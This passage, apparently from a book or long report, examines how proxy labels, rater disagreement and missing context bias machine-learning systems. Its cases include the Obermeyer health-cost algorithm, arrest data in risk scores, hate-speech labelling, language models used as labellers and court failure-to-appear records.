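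The gap arose from the label, because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict total medical costs. It predicted them well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their average cost was $8,442, so spending on them was very roughly four-fifths of spending on equally ill White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, such as transport, child care, distrust of doctors and discrimination.

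In the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, Autor (2025) presents the study to economics students as a puzzle. The algorithm does not use race as an input, it gives identical scores to patients with identical medical histories, and its scores are calibrated for both races. His hint is to ask what the algorithm predicts.

Cost was a reasonable choice because insurers record it carefully, sicker patients generally cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost.

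The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, swapped the two where the White patient was healthier, and continued until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. The swaps rely on how many illnesses each patient had that year, which no model could know in advance, so 46.5 per cent is not a forecast of what a better label would achieve.

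To test the effect of a better label, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label. They used two-thirds of their data for training and the rest for testing. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
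|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected by chronic conditions account for less of the hospital's total spending than those selected by total cost, but almost as much of its avoidable spending, which is more relevant because such programmes mainly prevent emergencies.

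Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they hardly changed the racial mix. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3 per cent Black. The actual figure was 19.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the developer tried a label that combined health with cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues planned to keep working with the developer, unpaid, to build better health measures into a later version.

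US regulators have since paid more attention to such tools, though mainly to their inputs. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule banning discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. It required federally funded providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Providers could still miss an algorithm that doesn't use race but is biased because of the label it predicts, although the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

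### Diagnoses depend on who gets tested

Replacing costs with diagnoses removes one source of bias but can leave another, because patients must see a doctor to get a diagnosis. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) discusses this problem in predicting strokes, which enter the record only if the patient seeks care and a doctor looks for them.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, one that sees doctors readily and one that avoids them, and 20 people in each group have a stroke in a given year. Some of the strokes are mild, and doctors diagnose 18 in the first group but only 10 in the second. A model trained on the diagnoses will estimate the risk at 1.8 per cent for the first group and 1 per cent for the second, although the true risk is 2 per cent in both. It will also treat anything in a patient's file that indicates frequent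 visits, such as a routine check-up, as a warning sign of stroke.

The features have the same weakness, since people who avoid doctors also have fewer past illnesses on file. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that models built on such records can reproduce and even magnify human errors of judgement.

This is harder to spot than the bank's problem with refused borrowers, because the file usually records an untested patient as not having had a stroke.

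*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) found that doctors test too many low-risk patients for heart attacks and too few high-risk ones. It suggests that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. To confirm the pattern, the study used differences in testing rates between hospital shifts, much as the New York bail study used differences between judges.

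A model of heart attacks could learn from doctors' opinions or from more direct evidence. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, by Obermeyer and Mullainathan, lists a change in the heart's electrical trace and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A test result is the better label because it doesn't repeat a doctor's misjudgement about who is ill. But only patients whom somebody chose to test have a result, so selective labels remain a problem.

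### Re-arrest as a measure of offending

Courts that use risk scores want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS, a score used in US courts, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Police never hear about many crimes, and some of the people they arrest are innocent. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools, but that the agreement would be falsely reassuring if those tools also relied on arrests.

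Racial gaps in re-arrest can come from differences in offending or in policing, as *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) points out. Suppose 30 per cent of released defendants reoffend in each of two invented neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in Northside and a quarter in Southside, so the re-arrest rates are 15 and 7.5 per cent. Adding neighbourhood to a model's features will improve its predictions of re-arrest, but the model will wrongly rate people from Northside as twice as likely to reoffend as people from Southside. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes the same argument about heavily policed neighbourhoods.

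Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate the size of the effect. They used arrest records from Harris County, Texas, to calculate the scores that four risk tools would give. To estimate crimes missing from the records, they divided arrests by an arrest rate. If police arrest one in ten people who commit some offence, then 50 arrests imply 500 offences. The arrest rates came from two national surveys, one in which people reported their own drug use and drunk driving and one in which victims reported crimes against them.

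On a scale from 0 to 100, the tools scored Black people 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than White people with similar arrest records, and 4.5 to 11 points higher than White people with similar estimated offending. The tools therefore look much less biased when the comparison treats arrests as crimes. The larger figures are only estimates, because national surveys may not describe one Texas county and the researchers had to guess which people had committed the unrecorded offences.

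Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by counting only arrests for violence, where police have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this approach on about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states. Police made an arrest in 56 per cent of cases with a White offender and 42 per cent of cases with a Black offender, which is the opposite of what critics of arrest data might expect.

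Much of the difference came from where the offences happened. Police in Memphis made arrests in 26 per cent of simple assaults, and 89 per cent of the offenders there were Black. The arrest rate in and around Nashville was 54 per cent, and 57 per cent of offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Arrest rates also varied by crime, averaging 73 per cent for murder across the states but only 29 per cent for rape, so re-arrest figures can badly understate the risk from sex offenders.

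The two studies suggest that arrest data are biased in different directions for different crimes and places, so no single correction would remove the bias. Fogliato and colleagues had no data on unreported incidents, so even their arrest rates are probably too high.

### How developers choose a label

Developers can rarely collect the ideal label. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they turned vague aims, such as the "authenticity" of student writing, into something a model could predict. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand.

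The data scientists wanted a target that was valid, but they also wanted it to be simple, predictable, portable and affordable. When a candidate failed one of these criteria, they might replace it with another outcome or combine several outcomes into one. When nothing worked, they sometimes gave up on the project.

Replacing a valid target with a more predictable one is risky because the model becomes less useful while its measured accuracy rises, which hides the loss. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that developers consider predictability when they choose a target.

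Guerdan and colleagues still see value in improvisation. In textbook measurement, researchers start with a construct and then collect data to fit it, which is seldom possible with existing records. They also found that tinkering led to good solutions that would have been hard to plan. The mixed label that cut the health algorithm's bias by 84 per cent combined outcomes that were already in the records.

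### How far better labels can go

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", and their own case supports this. The hospital already had better measures of illness than cost, and using them required knowledge of medicine and time to experiment, but no new statistical technique.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Black patients in the study were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94. Doctors may therefore have missed more of Black patients' illnesses, in which case the study understates the gap.

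The programme should go to the patients it would help most, and illness doesn't quite measure that either. Some very ill patients may gain little from extra appointments, while a nurse might keep a less ill patient out of hospital. Health systems nevertheless assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. A patient's benefit is the difference between what happens to them with the programme and without it, and no record contains both outcomes. This is another case of target specification bias, and choosing a different column in the data won't remove it. A hospital could estimate the average benefit for different kinds of patient by allocating some places by lottery.

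Tal recommends learning from the physicists who build atomic clocks. The definition of a second depends on an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists estimate how far each clock departs from this ideal and report the remaining uncertainty. A hospital could define its target as the risk of death if every pneumonia patient received the same care, estimate that risk using doctors' knowledge and statistical methods for inferring cause and effect, and report how uncertain the estimate is. But the hospital can't check its estimates by experiment as physicists can, because it would have to withhold intensive care from asthmatic patients.

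Sometimes people disagree about the construct itself. An insurer that wants to save money and a doctor who wants to treat the sickest patients could reasonably choose different labels for the same programme. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate these disagreements openly as disagreements about values, because the mathematics makes them harder for the people affected to see.

Offending is the hardest case, because no better record exists. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, who consider it "difficult—and perhaps impossible" to estimate the risk of true offending directly. An analyst can still test how much a result depends on assumptions about policing. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* lets the analyst do this by varying a number that represents the amount of label bias.

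In the invented example, suppose the analyst knows that police catch half of the reoffenders in Northside and somewhere between a quarter and a half of those in Southside. Northside's re-arrest rate of 15 per cent then means that 30 per cent of its defendants reoffend, while Southside's rate of 7.5 per cent means that somewhere between 15 and 30 per cent do. If a judge would treat Southside defendants differently at 15 per cent than at 30 per cent, the decision depends on a guess about what share of reoffenders the police catch there.

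A court can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting only whether defendants will come back for trial, as the model in the New York bail study did.

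## Whether human labellers give the right answer

The third premise is that human labellers, or raters, give the right answer. Developers pay them to judge things that can't be observed as directly as a defendant's return for trial, such as whether a comment is toxic or an outfit breaks a dress code, and train a model on their answers. The premise applies to Amsterdam's "investigation-worthy" labels and to the ratings developers use to train chatbots.

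### Why raters disagree

Raters often disagree, and simple percentages make them look closer than they are. If two raters each call 10 per cent of comments toxic, they will agree on 82 per cent of comments even if they choose at random. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For two such raters who agree on 88 per cent of comments:

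kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Well-known datasets have similar scores. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives 0.27 for GoEmotions, which is labelled for emotion, and 0.46 for HateXplain, which is labelled for hate speech.

Some disagreement comes from mistakes, as when a tired rater skips a line or clicks the wrong button. Taking the majority answer corrects these mistakes well. If each rater gets a clear case right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of five will be right 94 per cent of the time and a majority of fifteen more than 99 per cent.

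Other items are ambiguous. Without context, "You people never learn" could be an insult to an ethnic group or banter between football fans. Instructions can be ambiguous too. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found too little agreement to train a model on the labels. The researchers couldn't tell whether labellers had looked for explicit evaluations, implied ones or both, and concluded that the guidelines must specify which. Extra votes on an ambiguous item only measure how labellers split between the readings, but showing them the rest of the conversation or rewriting the instructions might resolve the ambiguity.

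People can also understand a comment the same way and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, give the example of religious advice about how women should dress, which some people consider sexist and others don't. Adding raters gives a more precise estimate of this disagreement but doesn't remove it.

A three-to-two vote doesn't show why the raters disagreed. To find out, a developer could ask the same raters again a week later, which would expose careless answers, and then show them more context. Any disagreement that remains after both steps is probably a real difference of view.

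### What a majority vote does

Most datasets keep only the majority's answer. The table shows how often a majority of randomly chosen raters would mark a comment as offensive, depending on what share of the population finds it offensive.

| People who find it offensive | Majority of 5 says offensive | Majority of 101 says offensive |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | almost never |
| 45% | 41% | 16% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
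| 70% | 84% | almost always |

When five raters decide a label by majority vote, the label on a divisive comment depends partly on which raters happen to see it. If a dataset holds 1,000 comments that each offend 30 per cent of people, about 160 will be labelled "offensive" and the rest won't, although all are equally divisive. A model that labels them all inoffensive will score 84 per cent on a held-out test. With 101 raters, nearly all the comments would be labelled inoffensive, and the labels wouldn't show that 30 per cent of people objected to each one.

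### Describing an item or judging it

The wording of the question also matters. A school that wants a model to enforce its dress code could ask people whether each photograph shows a short skirt, and let a computer apply the rule to their answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, call these descriptive labels. The school could instead tell people the rule and ask whether the outfit breaks it, which gives normative labels. The study used four invented rules to test whether the two kinds of label match.

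| Dataset | An item breaks the rule if it has any of these features |
|---|---|
| Clothing | high skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal | high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet (dogs in a block of flats) | large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comment | negative remarks about race, gender, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language |

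Each dataset had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each item under each condition. The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. People in the descriptive condition did not see the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. People in the normative condition read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

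The rules depend only on the features, so the two sets of labels should match, but the descriptive labels implied more violations in all four datasets. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for Clothing and Comment, and between 15 and 20 points for Meal and Pet. Labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 3.5 per cent of comments and 37.8 per cent of meals, rising to 63 per cent among the meals on which the describers disagreed most.

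Part of this gap could come from combining answers about separate features. If 8 per cent of people say yes to each of three doubtful features, independently, 22 per cent will say yes to at least one, which implies a violation. But people in the normative condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which combining answers can't explain. They may have adjusted their answers about the features to fit a verdict they had already given. However, the researchers found no significant difference between verdicts given before the questions about features and those given after.

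A third group answered the descriptive questions knowing the purpose of the labels, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. Their labels still differed from the normative ones. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on held-out items with normative labels. In every dataset, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and had a higher false positive rate. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For comments, using a larger language model improved accuracy by about 2 per cent, while training the small one on normative labels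 improved it by about 5.5 per cent, though results for comments varied a good deal between runs. Testing the models against additional descriptive labels would not have revealed the problem.

The gap may be a different size in other settings. The researchers picked items that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, and an ordinary stream of photographs would include more clear cases. The raters also knew that no real pupil or dog owner would suffer from their answers. If they were lenient because they feared harming someone, raters might be more lenient when the consequences are real.

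Balagopalan and colleagues consider the normative label arguably the correct one, since the model is supposed to reproduce people's judgement of violations. A school could prefer the descriptive labels on the grounds that leniency tends to favour some pupils over others. It would then be enforcing a harsher rule than people apply when they know the rule, and it should say so. The researchers ask anyone who publishes a dataset to disclose the question labellers answered. In Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi calls the result "an important warning" for a field that often uses datasets without examining how people labelled them.

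### Dialect and the raters' backgrounds

Early evidence that labels depend on who gives them came from research on African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a model on about 25,000 tweets that raters had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The model agreed with the raters on 94.3 per cent of tweets in African American English and 87.5 per cent of tweets in English more typical of White users. Yet among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3 per cent of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in the English more typical of White users. The model could make this error often and still be accurate because the raters had labelled most tweets in the dataset offensive, including an especially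 large share of those in African American English. If only 100 of 1,000 tweets are inoffensive, wrongly flagging 46 of them lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points.

The study also showed that the labels changed with the instructions raters received. Raters given no information about the writer said 42.5 per cent of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1 per cent when the researchers pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1 per cent when they asked raters to consider the writer's likely race. Some raters may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge, but others had probably misread an unfamiliar way of speaking. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found racial bias in every dataset it tested. Even a model trained on experts' labels flagged tweets associated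 with Black users as sexist almost twice as often as those associated with White users.

Raters' labels also vary with their beliefs. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. For anti-Black posts, scores from Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity scorer, were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on that scale.

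When most raters share a misunderstanding, a larger panel is more likely to give the wrong label. Suppose one rater in ten speaks the dialect a comment is written in, and 10 per cent of speakers find the comment offensive, compared with 60 per cent of other people. A majority of five random raters will mark it offensive 59 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 will do so more than 99 per cent of the time. A majority of five raters who all speak the dialect will do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

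A more recent paper, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), compares members of a targeted group with outsiders. Its 828 raters labelled 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Each post had six ratings, half of them from members of the group it was about. The insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. That figure alone proves little, because if 30 per cent of people find a post toxic, two panels of three drawn from the same crowd will reach different majorities about a third of the time. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence. Outsiders saw more harm than insiders in posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but less in posts about Asians. A correction that made every rater stricter or more lenient would therefore help some groups and hurt others.

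In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) found that no characteristic of the raters, such as age, gender or race, reliably predicted their ratings by itself in the two datasets they analysed in full. The wording of the text mattered most, and some traits mattered in combination with it. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older raters' answers more than younger raters' answers. Their method also allowed for each rater's tendency to give high or low ratings, which they say may explain why an earlier analysis of the same data did find demographic effects. The result is compatible with the insider and outsider differences, because those depend on whom a post is about. It suggests that a demographically balanced panel won't be enough if nobody on it understands the text.

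Current moderation systems still handle unfamiliar language poorly. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages on pairs of messages that look alike, one hateful and one harmless. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart.

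### Whether every ground truth is constructed

Machine-learning researchers use "ground truth" to mean the labels they train and test models on. The term comes from remote sensing, where it meant measurements taken on the ground rather than readings of images taken from far away. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* that the name is misleading because people decide what to measure, which categories to use and whose answers count. Different decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task.

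Some of their examples don't involve opinions. A model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was right 74 per cent of the time. When its developers merged the types into five, a new model reached 92 per cent. Which set of labels is right depends on what the labels are for, such as choosing where to land a rover. A popular dataset labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous, based on a field guide. Its creator put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and the dataset doesn't record which ones they were. This is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but a toxicologist would wrongly conclude from it that some harmless mushrooms are poisonous.

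Högberg and colleagues argue that even good datasets do not simply represent natural facts, because tracing how people made one always reveals choices that could have gone another way. Radiologists disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings, which is a problem for those who treat experts as reliable instruments. Collecting more data, or more kinds of data, may improve a model without removing the choices behind its labels. To the objection that documenting these choices and disagreements takes too much work, they reply that people need the documentation to know where a model can be relied on.

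Their case is strong for the categories themselves but weaker for the labels people assign once the categories are fixed. People decide what counts as poisonous, but a field guide that lists a deadly mushroom as edible is still wrong. Labels can therefore be constructed and also mistaken, so they remain worth checking. The most practical proposal is to build more than one ground truth for the same problem and see how much the results change. Balagopalan and colleagues did this with their two sets of labels, and a developer with only a few hundred items available could do it too.

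### Keeping every answer

One response to disagreement among raters is to keep the minority's answers. With soft labels, a comment that two out of three raters call sexist gets a training target of two-thirds instead of 1. A "perspectivist" model predicts each rater's answer separately.

Bazaid and Zubiaga tried both methods on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect. Models made more errors on comments the raters disagreed on. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters' answers on these comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones, and the overall score hardly changed. Neither method reliably identified which comments people would disagree on, so a platform couldn't rely on them to choose comments for human review.

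Three raters may be too few. If 30 per cent of people object to a comment, then about a third of the time all three raters will accept it and it will look uncontroversial. It also helps to know who the raters were. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, lists datasets that record details such as raters' religion, education and politics. With such data, a developer can predict how a chosen panel would vote, for example one drawn mainly from the people a comment is about.

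The platform still has to leave the comment up or take it down. It could remove anything that offends half of all users, or 30 per cent, or most members of the targeted group. The full spread of answers doesn't determine which policy is best, but it lets people see and dispute the choice, which is left implicit when a majority vote sets the label.

### Language models as labellers

Language models can label millions of comments cheaply and without fatigue, and some do it well. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers, but also evidence that language models generally have difficulty predicting where people will disagree.

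Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found an error that the usual checks miss. The study used 1.25 million news comments that people had already labelled, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half its raters did. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12 per cent of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a related word, and 51 per cent of those that contained four or more such words. Individual human raters, judged against the majority of the other raters, flagged 6 and 10 per cent respectively. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

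Over-flagging "you" as toxic can produce a false scientific finding. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points according to the human labels. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two-thirds of the false rise. All seven language models in the study over-flagged "you". When Yue and Vance set each model to flag as many comments as people did, the two that agreed best with the human labels distorted the trend most, so a researcher choosing the model with the highest kappa would have picked one of the worst for measuring this trend.

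Asking Haiku to label each comment five times and taking the majority would mostly repeat the same mistakes, because its errors aren't independent from one run to the next. When it labelled a sample of comments a second time, only 2.4 per cent of its flags changed.

Other studies have found errors that depend on whom a comment is about. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), two models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that language models were generally less likely to rate comments about gay people as hateful than its statistical model predicted. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested how models moderate slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 overall, and for the n-word nearly every model did worse than chance.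 Replacing human raters with a language model has therefore not solved the problem that the 2019 studies found.

The choice of model and instructions also affects what researchers conclude from the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, and used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by indicating a false one. Using 100 human labels alone kept the rate of false discoveries to around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for mixtures of human and machine labels without a statistical correction. Yue and Vance's results show that a newer model can still make systematic errors, although today's models are more capable.

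Yue and Vance propose having people label a random sample, chosen with known probabilities, and using those labels to correct the model's. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rising trend found with Haiku's labels. This correction makes language models much safer to use for measuring trends, but it treats the majority label among the human labellers as the right answer. The people who labelled these comments saw each one without the comment it replied to, and the correction would preserve any misreadings that resulted.

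### Training without labels

A model can also learn from unlabelled data. A common method in computer vision makes two altered copies of a photograph, perhaps by cropping or flipping it, and trains the model to treat them as the same. Lao (2026) argues in *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning* that human choices remain in both the data and the objective. Photographers put tigers in the centre of the frame, and pictures of cups on the web often show the handle on the right. Flipping an image doesn't change whether it shows a cup, but it can reverse the meaning of a road sign, so somebody has to decide which changes the model should ignore.

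Lao considers the objection that all learning needs assumptions, so the distinction is only a matter of words. He agrees that learning needs assumptions and says this is a reason to state them, since a method that works on neatly framed photographs may fail on microscope images. He also accepts that some regularities a model uses come from geometry or motion rather than human preferences.

Lao's evidence concerns images, but unlabelled text has a similar limit. A model could learn from a billion unlabelled comments which ones resemble each other, and this might greatly reduce the number of labels a platform needs. But somebody would still have to judge at least a few comments, because the model couldn't learn from unlabelled text which ones the platform ought to remove, and the platform would have to decide whose judgement to use.

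## Whether what the record leaves out matters

Suppose Joan Pruitt, the fictional food-benefit applicant, gets a summons for a minor offence and misses her court date. The court's file will show that she missed it, but not whether her manager changed her shift that morning or her sister fell ill and couldn't mind the children. Anyone who judges Joan from the file alone relies on premise 4, that what the record omits would not change the decision.

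A record can leave out context, meaning the circumstances that give an act its meaning. A patient who collects painkillers from four doctors might be addicted, or might have a disease that needs four specialists. A record can also leave out constraints, the things a person was unable to do. Constraints narrow a person's choice set, the options open to them when they acted. If Joan couldn't leave her children alone, coming to court was hardly in her choice set, but her row in the data looks the same as that of someone who stayed at home to watch television.

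Neither omission looks like missing data in the usual sense. If Joan leaves the income box on a form blank, an analyst can see the gap, count how many other people left it blank, and ask her for the figure or estimate it. A court file has no box for child care, so every field is full and a routine check for missing values finds nothing wrong.

### When an omission misleads

Every record leaves out nearly everything about a person, and often this costs only precision. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files and half of them own a car. Ten per cent of the car owners will miss court, and 30 per cent of the others. A model that has no data on cars predicts the average:

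P(missed | file) = P(missed | file, car) × P(car | file) + P(missed | file, no car) × P(no car | file)

= 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.20

A clerk can safely use this figure to estimate how many people will turn up. It is wrong for each individual, but the errors cancel out in the total.

The errors stop cancelling out within groups if the missing fact is related to group membership. Suppose half the defendants live in Ashby, where 80 per cent own a car, and half in Thorpe, where 20 per cent do. The true rates are 14 per cent in Ashby and 26 per cent in Thorpe, but the model gives everyone 20 per cent. Adding the town as a feature would correct both averages but raise the score of Thorpe's car owners from 20 to 26 per cent, although their actual risk is 10 per cent.

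An omission can also mislead if the missing fact is relevant to the decision. A free bus pass might help defendants without a car but would do little for the rest. If the record doesn't show who has a car, an official with 100 passes to give away can't use a score of 20 per cent to choose who gets them.

The records used to train the pneumonia model left out an earlier decision to send asthmatic patients to intensive care, so the model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Adding a column for treatment might not have been enough to correct it. If every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, the records would contain none on ordinary care for comparison. Caruana opposed using the neural network because nobody could tell what similar patterns it had learned. In 2015 he and his colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model that shows the effect of each feature separately.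 A doctor can then spot a suspicious one and remove it, but only if the doctor knows what the record omits.

### One label for fleeing, forgetting and having no ride

US courts generally record a defendant's absence as a "failure to appear", whatever the reason for it. *Defining Flight Risk* (Gouldin, 2018) distinguishes defendants who flee the area, those who stay but actively avoid court, and those whose absences cost less to remedy and are easier to prevent. Each group calls for a different response, but the risk scores that judges consult do not distinguish between them.

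Few defendants disappear for good. In 2009, 17 per cent of felony defendants released before trial missed at least one court date, but only 3 per cent were still missing after a year. Some courts record a failure to appear at once, while others phone the family, offer another chance and record one only if the judge issues a warrant. Gouldin adds that past failures to appear were becoming the main factor in the scores. Someone who misses a hearing because the bus didn't come will therefore get a higher score after the next arrest, so leaving the reason out of the record distorts a feature as well as the label.

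Pew Charitable Trusts' *Court Reminders Have Broad Bipartisan Support* (2025) reports poll answers on why respondents or somebody in their household had missed court. Thirty-seven per cent said they forgot, 18 per cent had work or other obligations, and 8 per cent each never received notice, had no ride or were afraid of going to jail. These figures cover civil, family and traffic cases as well as criminal ones, and people on the run are unlikely to answer a poll.

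The poll asked for one main reason, but people often have several. *Failure to Appear in Court* (Currin, 2026), a review for Dane County, Wisconsin, describes a survey of 432 people in Kentucky and Utah who had been arrested for missing court. Seventy-nine per cent gave two or more reasons. Avoiding court on purpose was among the least common reasons, though people facing more serious charges reported it more often.

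Currin also describes interviews with 50 people in Lake County, Illinois. One of them, Jack, was homeless. His shelter dropped him at a library each day and told him to stay until 2.30 p.m. or risk losing his bed for the night. He phoned and emailed the office that supervises defendants before trial, wrongly thinking this would reschedule his hearing. *Illinois Is Helping People Awaiting Trial Get Back to Court* (Covert, 2026) describes another Illinois defendant, R.J. Horacek, who has no car and lives a six-hour walk from the court. The Lake County researchers decided that "failure to appear" was the wrong name for such cases. Safety and Justice Challenge's *Lake County Getting to Court as Scheduled* (2023) instead uses "recorded court absence", which describes what the file shows without implying a reason.

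Kang-Brown (2026), in *How many jail stays are due to missed court dates?*, estimates that 546,000 US jail bookings a year involve nothing except a missed court date. Kang-Brown, who works for the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group, extrapolated the figure from the online rosters of 562 jails, assuming those jails are typical. The briefing also cites a Philadelphia study in which police officers called to testify missed court in 31 per cent of cases, a higher rate than defendants, though officers don't usually face jail for it.

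### Trials of reminders and free transport

If people miss court because they have weighed the penalty and decided to risk it, reminding them of the date should make little difference. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah tested this in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020). In New York City, where they ran the study, about 40 per cent of people summoned for minor offences, such as drinking in public, missed their court date. The old summons form put the date near the bottom and the warning about an arrest warrant only on the back. A new form moved the date and place to the top and the warning to the front.

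Police officers switched forms when they ran out of old ones or a supervisor handed out new pads. The researchers compared people who got one of an officer's last old forms with those who got one of the same officer's first new ones. Missed court dates fell by 6.2 percentage points from 47 per cent. The forms were not assigned at random, but the two groups had similar offences and similar histories of missing court.

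The text-message study was a randomised trial of 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number. Among those who got no texts before their court date, 37.9 per cent missed it. Three texts in the week before court reduced this by 8 percentage points on average. The two kinds of message that warned of a warrant reduced it by 8.9 and 9.9 points, compared with 6 points for messages that only gave the details and helped people plan.

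Texts prevented about 8 of every 38 missed court dates, so at least the defendants who came because of a text can't have been determined to stay away. Fishbane and colleagues conclude that many defendants didn't know the date or the penalty. Some might have known both and changed their minds when a text made the warrant seem more likely. But in an online experiment, 38 per cent of people could recall the court date shortly after seeing the new form, compared with 19 per cent for the old one. And when New York stopped issuing warrants for missed dates in many low-level cases in 2017, absences didn't rise significantly. Both results suggest that people miss court more from ignorance and forgetting than from calculation, at least for minor offences.

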